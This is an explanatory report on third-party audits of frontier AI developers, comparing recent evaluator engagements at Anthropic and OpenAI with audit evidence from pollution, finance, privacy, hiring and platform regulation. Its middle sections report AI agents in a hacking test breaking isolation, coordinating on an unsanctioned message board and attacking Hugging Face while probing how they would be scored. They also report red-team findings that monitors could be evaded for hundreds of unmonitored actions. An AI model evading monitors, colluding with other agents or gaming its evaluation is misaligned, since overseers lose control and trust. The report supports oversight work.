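Anthropic published a Risk Report in August 2026. METR staff reviewed one section of it, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

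Such reviews can easily miss failures that the company has not noticed. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reviewer could hardly have found the gap by reading the previous report, however carefully, but an auditor might have found it by sending test requests through every product.

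METR has also assessed developers without starting from a company's own report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a developer has just released a model. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

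### Redactions and vetoes

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's March and October 2026 reviews but did not. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR also checked the five passages Anthropic had cut from the public version of its own report, and agreed that publishing them would disadvantage Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk.

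Redactions mattered far more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviewed researchers and used informal polls of staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

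METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, which would increase the risks. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to take METR's word for much of the analysis.

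Because METR had access to the private version of the August Risk Report, readers learned something they could not have learned from the public version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic stated publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Privately, its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, so an assessor checking only for false statements might not have objected to it.

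### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its August report on the attack, METR described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would be scored. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general later sued OpenAI, alleging that this was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

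Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit carried out the investigation. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total. If the three had spent eight hours a day on the messages and files alone, they would have had about seven seconds for each. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

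Future investigators will probably have to rely on AI in the same way, because no team could read so much material. They could make their conclusions more trustworthy by personally rereading a random sample of the records and publishing how often the AI agents had misread them.

Another engagement overlapped with the investigation. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them and did not let their devices leave the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that an agent could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

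OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not independently disclose whether it had done so. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. In a Type 2 audit, the auditor would normally retest a repaired control before relying on it.

METR says that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, so OpenAI should not have paid it for either engagement.

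### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, its first step towards the embedded evaluators that Amodei had promised. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's but was still working out the details, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

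The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Among other conditions, they wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the developers and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture could lose a large contract if it displeases Anthropic, even if Anthropic's payments do not depend on the findings.

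The arrangement with METR, which uses its own money, took longer to negotiate. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report that NDTV republished as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams.

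The evaluators at Anthropic cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but the company says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The team is not allowed to pass what it learns even to METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

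Anthropic has no veto over what this team publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. These are much better terms than METR had for its earlier reviews.

Anthropic reserves these terms for the evaluators it trusts most. It is developing three tiers of access:

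- In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.
- In the top tier, they also have access like an employee's.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. That prospect gives SecureBio some reason to be lenient, so it would be better if Anthropic set out in advance what SecureBio has to do to move up.

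### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. It presented the agreements as the first phase of a larger programme and as support for its commitments under the White House Accord.

Apollo Research has the most clearly defined task. Six people will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and will publish two reports. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

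Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that OpenAI might still want to buy would not usually count as a disinterested auditor, even if its technical work is excellent.

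All four can publish their findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

Critics argue that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in an NPR article that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for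 copyright infringement, adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team.

The restriction on conversations seems the most damaging. An employee who thinks managers ignored a warning may not want them to know she is talking to an assessor. Messages between staff could also reveal doubts that never reached a formal report. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more open to staff conversations, but it is a pilot at a single company, while the other arrangement covers four organisations with different tasks.

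OpenAI said that embedded evaluations have no established standards, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and help develop good practices. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to formally confirm what they have learned in conversation. Narrow access may be enough to answer Apollo's four questions, but Altman promised broader access.

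OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI lost an employee who knew how outside investigators work. The three later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. The NPR article gives no reason for the dismissals, and their timing doesn't prove that OpenAI fired the three over their views on evaluators.

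### Comparison with a Type 2 audit

Most of these assessors wrote their own questions instead of working from fixed criteria. To turn the test of OpenAI's monitors into a Type 2 audit, OpenAI and the auditor would have to agree in writing on what the monitors must catch. The auditor would then test them at intervals over perhaps six months, check any repairs, and sign an opinion on whether the monitors had worked throughout that period.

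Most of the completed work fits AAL-1, the lowest AI Assurance Level, because the assessors relied largely on short tests and the companies' own statements. METR's October review falls below AAL-1 because it used a single document. The Hugging Face investigators could read internal records, as auditors at AAL-2 do, but they had six days on site, and even AAL-1 assumes at least a few weeks. METR and Redwood's test of the monitors was also too short for AAL-2. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research came closer to AAL-2 but covered only one question.

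The METR team inside Anthropic could reach AAL-2 if it stays for several months and tests samples of records itself. To reach AAL-3, it would need authority to examine any system, including the architecture that Anthropic now withholds. Apollo could also reach AAL-2 for its four claims if OpenAI gives it enough data to check them independently. SecureBio's review of one chapter is AAL-1 at most. Faculty's work is not defined clearly enough to assign it a level, and Goodfire's is closer to consulting than to an audit.

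| Engagement | Fixed criteria | Defined period | Sample testing | Formal opinion | Control over publication | Repetition | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 audit | Yes | Often 6 or 12 months | Yes | Yes | Auditor controls the opinion, company shares the report | Regular | Similar to AAL-2 |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | No | Follows Anthropic's reports | Little | No, but a stated conclusion | Anthropic could redact, and veto at least two | Five reviews in about a year | AAL-1 or lower |
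| METR's Frontier Risk Report | No | February to March 2026 | Tests of models | No | Developers approved confidential details | Planned | AAL-1 |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research | No | 11 weeks of work | Polls, interviews and test scores | No, but a stated conclusion | METR, with heavy redactions | Single study | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| Hugging Face investigation | No | One incident | AI agents read many of the records | No | METR published its findings | Single investigation | Below AAL-1 |
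| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | No | The system up to 21 July | Attacks on monitors | No | Summary only, and OpenAI could redact it | Another test provisionally agreed | AAL-1 |
| METR inside Anthropic | No | Continuing | Possible | No | METR, with narrow redactions | Continuing | Up to AAL-2 |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | No | The August report | Review of one chapter | No | Anthropic must approve | Second review | AAL-1 at most |
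| Apollo at OpenAI | Four agreed claims | Four months | Selected models and records | No, but conclusions on each claim | Apollo, after redactions | Pilot | Up to AAL-2 |
| METR at OpenAI | No | One training run | Checkpoints and records | No | METR, after redactions | First phase | AAL-1 to AAL-2 |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No | First phase | Review of OpenAI's tests | No | Transluce, after redactions | First phase | AAL-1 |

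## Have third-party audits worked in other fields?

An audit can work in three senses: the auditor reports the truth, the company behaves better because of the report, and fewer people are harmed. Researchers have good evidence from other fields about whether reports are truthful, less about companies' behaviour, and very little about harm.

| Audits | Did auditors report truthfully? | Did companies change? | Did harm fall? |
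|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution in Gujarat, India | Often not, until a trial changed how they were hired and checked | Yes, mainly the worst polluters | Probably, but researchers could only estimate it |
| Working conditions in factories | They reported less when the factory paid | Unclear | Not measured |
| US financial audits | Inspectors still find poorly supported opinions | Some evidence for internal controls | Disputed |
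| Facebook's privacy controls | One clean report covered a period of serious trouble | Unclear | Not measured |
| Hiring algorithms in New York City | Few employers published an audit | Unclear | Not measured |
| Large online platforms in the EU | Often on specific duties, rarely on wider risks | One platform rejected the advice and changed auditor | Not measured |

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

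The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different way of hiring and checking auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to have an auditor measure their air and water pollution three times a year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke its licence for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for a year's audit, although doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

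The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. They also sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, they tied pay to how closely the auditors' readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors.

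Towards the end, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but according to the engineers' readings, only 41% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

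Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. This was not because better auditors had joined the trial, since some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly where the researchers had assigned them. Some cheating continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

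About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution. The size of the difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think those readings were real.

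The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but those slightly over the limit did not, probably because the regulator's penalties gave them little to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution of up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

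The experiment has other limits. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but they did not randomise that change separately. The trial lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them. About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year.

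The researchers tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant from lower pollution, against costs of $1,300. They cautioned that these numbers rest on strong assumptions, and they did not measure whether anyone's health improved.

### Which auditors report more violations

Clothing, electronics and toy brands commonly hire auditors to check whether their suppliers obey rules on child labour, working hours and safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The researchers compared audits of the same factory with one another, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results.

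An average audit found 6.5 violations.

| Difference between audits | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| One of the auditors had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | About 5% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more courses | One more violation |

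More experienced teams also reported more, though each extra year of experience added less than the last. Graduate degrees made no clear difference. This is mildly encouraging for efforts to build a new profession, because auditing firms can provide short practical courses much faster than universities can produce graduates.

Unlike the Gujarat researchers, Short and colleagues had nobody to repeat the inspections, so they could not tell whether a team that reported more violations was more accurate or just stricter. The auditing company also did not assign teams at random, but it chose them mostly by language and availability, so it is less likely that the best teams got the worst factories.

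It is also unclear whether the audits improved the factories. On average, a factory's second audit found 0.9 fewer violations than its first, and its fourth found 2.8 fewer. Managers may have fixed the problems or learned to hide them. Surprise visits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Some auditors have told Human Rights Watch that they were asked to delete findings, or to pass on serious ones orally or by email and leave them out of the report.

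Counting violations can also mislead, because a locked emergency exit and a shortage of first-aid supplies each count as one. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan that auditors had certified a few weeks earlier. Some were trapped behind locked exits, which the certification standard prohibited.

### Judgements that clients pay for

Financial auditors work in a more closely supervised profession, but their clients pay them too. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other services. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had a valuable reputation to protect, but it approved accounts that concealed large debts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

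There is more systematic evidence on credit rating agencies, which Scholl compares to private AI verifiers. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011. Griffin and Tang examined an agency where two teams judged the same complex packages of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the size of the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

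Neither study was an experiment, but together with the evidence from Gujarat and the factory audits, they make it hard to believe that professional standards alone keep auditors honest when the client can switch to another auditor.

### What inspectors find in financial audits

Since the Enron scandal, the PCAOB has inspected the auditors of listed companies. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and look for serious deficiencies, meaning cases in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it.

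Among the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). It then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). EY's count fell from 18 of 64 audits to 3 of 64 in a single year (Accounting Today, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*), a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

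The Big Four's audits may have improved, or the PCAOB's inspections may have become less strict. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of about 17%, and that the PCAOB has not explained why the result was so much better. Ellis (2026) reports that the PCAOB's leadership was replaced and its budget cut in the past year, under pressure from the Trump administration to deregulate.

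Inspectors still found many faults outside the Big Four in 2025. The fault rates at the next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were 34% and 33%. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that, in a separate programme for auditors of brokerage firms, inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected, down from more than 75% the year before. These figures suggest that the PCAOB did not simply stop looking for faults, but it may still have treated the Big Four more leniently.

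According to the PCAOB's (2026) report on Deloitte, a deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the company's financial statements contain a material misstatement, unless the auditor's opinion was incorrect. The company's accountants may have prepared the statements well even though the auditor did not check them properly. Deficiency rates also do not describe all audits, because inspectors choose many of the audits they review for their risk. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's view, adds that inspection findings are not meant as a full assessment of a firm's quality.

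### Benefits and costs of auditing internal controls

Research on Section 404(b), which requires auditors of larger listed companies to give an opinion on internal controls, comes closer to measuring benefits. In a 2017 study, Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated that small companies exempt from the requirement saved about $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of these companies probably had weak controls that they did not disclose, and the researchers estimated that leaving those weaknesses in place reduced earnings by about $719 million. They also estimated that investors were slow to learn of the problems, which delayed a fall of about $935 million in the companies' market value.

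If these estimates are right, the exemption cost shareholders more than it saved. But the researchers had to use a statistical model to predict which companies had undisclosed weaknesses, because no auditor had given an opinion on their controls. Adding the delayed fall in value to the lost earnings would also overstate the wealth destroyed, because investors who sold before the bad news gained at the expense of those who bought.

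SEC staff reached a similar conclusion about somewhat larger companies, whose publicly traded shares were worth between $75 million and $250 million. They found no specific evidence that the savings from an exemption would justify the loss of investor protection (Insurance Journal, 2011).

Critics say the requirement costs too much. At a congressional hearing in June 2025, Representative Ann Wagner said that it can cost a small company more than $1 million a year (Ho, 2025, *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens*). In written testimony to the same subcommittee, Cunningham (2025) argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act "too often prioritizes process over performance" and called for a reassessment of 404(b). *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), supports part of the complaint. Large companies spend more on compliance,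 but small ones find it more burdensome. The GAO also notes that companies with less reliable financial reports tend to be smaller. The exemptions therefore help many of the companies that can least afford an audit, including some that most need one.

There is much less evidence about SOC 2. The AICPA's warnings about rushed and formulaic examinations are good reasons to distrust a cheap, fast report, but they do not show how many SOC 2 reports lack proper support. Someone could find out by repeating the tests behind a random sample of reports, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

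### Facebook's privacy assessments

The audits that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) imposed on Facebook are more like the AI proposals, because the assessor examined a technology company's controls over a long period. The FTC, which protects American consumers, had accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy. A settlement that became final in 2012 required the company to hire an independent assessor every two years for 20 years.

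The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that they were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. Yet in December 2015 Facebook had learned that a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. Facebook later said that up to 87 million people might have been affected.

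PwC could not have prevented most of the data collection, which happened before the period PwC assessed. But a thorough assessor would have tested how Facebook checked that outside apps obeyed its rules, and how it responded when it learned that one had broken them. Someone who read only PwC's conclusion would have had no reason to worry about Facebook's checks or its response.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The FTC must now approve the assessor, who must rely on independent sampling and testing rather than primarily on managers' assertions. In 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. The stricter rules may well have made this assessment more critical than the earlier one, but the privacy programme had also changed, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the rules.

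### Hiring algorithms in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and must publish the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers do not have to explain why they posted nothing. An employer may not use an automated hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the legal definition.

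The city's enforcement agency had the same difficulty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the agency's enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

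Even full compliance might not have made hiring fairer, because the law requires employers to publish the audit results but not to stop using a tool that favours one group. The city was relying on public embarrassment to change employers' behaviour, and employers that publish nothing mostly avoid that embarrassment.

### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to what advocates want for AI. Under Article 37, very large online platforms and search engines must pay an independent auditor to check every year whether they comply with the law. Nineteen companies published their first audit reports in late 2024.

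Auditors were willing to criticise the platforms. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts adverse or qualified opinions on 18 of the 19 platforms. KPMG, whose staff wrote the article, audits some of them. In the next round, auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation than on any other area, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments* calls the first reports a step forward because no law had previously required audits of how social media companies affect society.

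Auditors were much more cautious about Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as threats to public health, elections or fundamental rights. Albert (2025) read all 19 audit reports for *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* and found that auditors had mostly checked procedures. They confirmed that a platform had documented a risk assessment and listed a response to each risk, and usually reached a positive conclusion.

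For example, a platform must do a new risk assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. In at least three audits, the auditor recommended a clearer policy on when to do this. But no auditor in these cases told the platform that it should have assessed a particular feature, which would have required deciding what counts as critical. Albert points out that this left the platforms to define much of the standard they were judged by.

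DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) makes similar criticisms and adds that auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) found significant problems with how auditors performed even the simpler duty of verifying the data that platforms publish about themselves. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) examines a method that may help, in which auditors sample content and analyse whether it is legal. They would learn more about actual harm this way than from reading policy documents.

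Auditors also withheld conclusions when a regulator was already investigating. An industry group whose members include Deloitte, EY, KPMG and BDO advised them to do this in many such cases, on the grounds that the European Commission might have evidence they had not seen. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok therefore received no opinion on some of their duties to manage systemic risks, so readers learned less about companies that were under investigation. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared being contradicted later.

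FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, gave conclusions despite the Commission's investigation and was the only auditor to give any negative ones on systemic risk. X had a policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people, and treated this only as a way to reduce risk. FTI objected that leaving the posts up could also create risk, which X had not assessed. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but failed to produce it.

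X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, but future auditors could reasonably conclude that they will lose clients if they are candid. The Commission's own investigation led to a €120 million fine in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. At that point, the Commission had not yet ruled on X's management of systemic risk.

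### What carries over to AI developers

The most transferable finding is that auditors' behavior depends on how they are chosen, paid and checked. This has held in such different industries that it probably applies to AI too. In Gujarat, the same firms reported truthfully under one system and less truthfully under another, so recruiting honest people to audit AI developers would not be enough.

Having a second team repeat a sample of the auditor's work should also help, at least where the work has a definite result to check. The team could recheck a sample of release approvals, or the share of prohibited requests that a filter blocks. Rechecking would not work as well for the claim that a model has no hidden goals, because both teams might run the same flawed test and agree. Paying auditors for accuracy could even do harm there, because an auditor who found a danger that the second team missed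 would look inaccurate and earn less.

Honest reports are also unlikely to change much unless someone acts on them. The Gujarat plants cleaned up where they faced severe penalties, and X ignored its auditor while no penalty followed. A developer that stands to lose billions by delaying a model will probably not delay it because of a critical paragraph in an annual report. The Gujarat regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, an approach that may suit AI better than pollution because a few extreme AI failures could cause most of the harm. But a regulator can punish a plant after a bad reading and expect it to improve, whereas an AI developer's first extreme failure might be the catastrophe the audit was supposed to prevent.

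A regulator could list every frontier AI developer because there are only a few, whereas New York officials did not know which employers used hiring algorithms. The regulator might still miss a model that a developer uses only internally.

On the other hand, nobody could run the Gujarat experiment with a handful of developers. Suppose there are five, and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance that ten years pass without a disaster is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If audits cut the risk in half, that chance would rise to about 78%. Whether a disaster happened in those ten years would therefore be weak evidence of whether the audits worked. Researchers could still measure whether auditors report truthfully and whether developers fix what they find, by planting known faults or sending in a second audit team.

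The benefit of rotating auditors is harder to judge. A new team finds slightly more violations at a factory, but it can learn the site in a day, whereas an auditor may need months to understand an AI developer's training systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in industries where getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

The EU platform audits are probably the best guide to how the first AI audits will go, because they also involve a few powerful technology companies and risks with no agreed measure. Auditors reported failures when the law set a specific duty, but fell back on checking documents when they had to judge whether a platform had managed its risks well enough. An AI auditor working from equally vague criteria would be tempted to confirm that a developer has written a safety case without assessing whether its argument is sound.

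## Who would the auditors be, who pays them and who checks them?

No existing organisation is clearly able to audit a frontier developer alone, because the work ranges from checking approval logs to judging whether a model's answer about a virus is dangerous. In their guidelines, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology and his colleagues also call for experts in privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

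### The present supply

| Kind of organisation | Examples | Work it suits | Main weakness as an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation nonprofits | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio | Testing models, reviewing training records and risk reports | Small teams, little practice in judging companies against fixed criteria |
| Commercial evaluators | Faculty, Goodfire | Repeating evaluations, studying how models work inside | May sell developers other services |
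| Accounting and consulting firms | Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC | Sampling approvals, access records and incident reports | Tend to check documents when the criteria are vague |
| Security testers | Irregular | Attacking filters, networks and the storage of weights | May have built or tested the same systems for the developer |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests that involve weapons or state secrets | Slow hiring, exposure to political pressure |

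Other organisations may start offering audits. The heads of FAR.AI, SaferAI, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, which all test AI systems or study their risks, signed a September 2026 letter on evaluators' independence. They signed as individuals, so their signatures aren't evidence that their organisations want to do audits.

Teams are small for the task. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo assigned six to OpenAI. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin, a podcast host who favours strict oversight, says there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth. If there were five frontier developers and a thorough audit of each took 20 people all year, the audits would need only 100 people, but a regulator would need more qualified people in reserve to replace a bad team or rotate good ones.

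Computing is expensive too. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. That is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a whole audit at the lowest assurance level. OpenAI covered the cost with free credits. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies, and free credits are not a salary, but an investigator who relies on them would have to stop or find the money elsewhere if the company withdrew them.

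### A lead auditor with specialists

A lead auditor could cover all the work by hiring specialists and combining their findings. For Model K's developer, she might ask an accounting firm to check a sample of release approvals and a security company to try to gain access to the weights. Biologists from a nonprofit could test the filters while a fourth team reads the training logs. Each team would report what it tested, what it found and what it could not examine.

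The lead auditor then looks for connections between the reports. If the accountants find that the company loosened a filter in April, she asks the biologists to repeat their tests with the looser filter. She signs the overall opinion and is responsible for all of it, including the parts based on other auditors' work.

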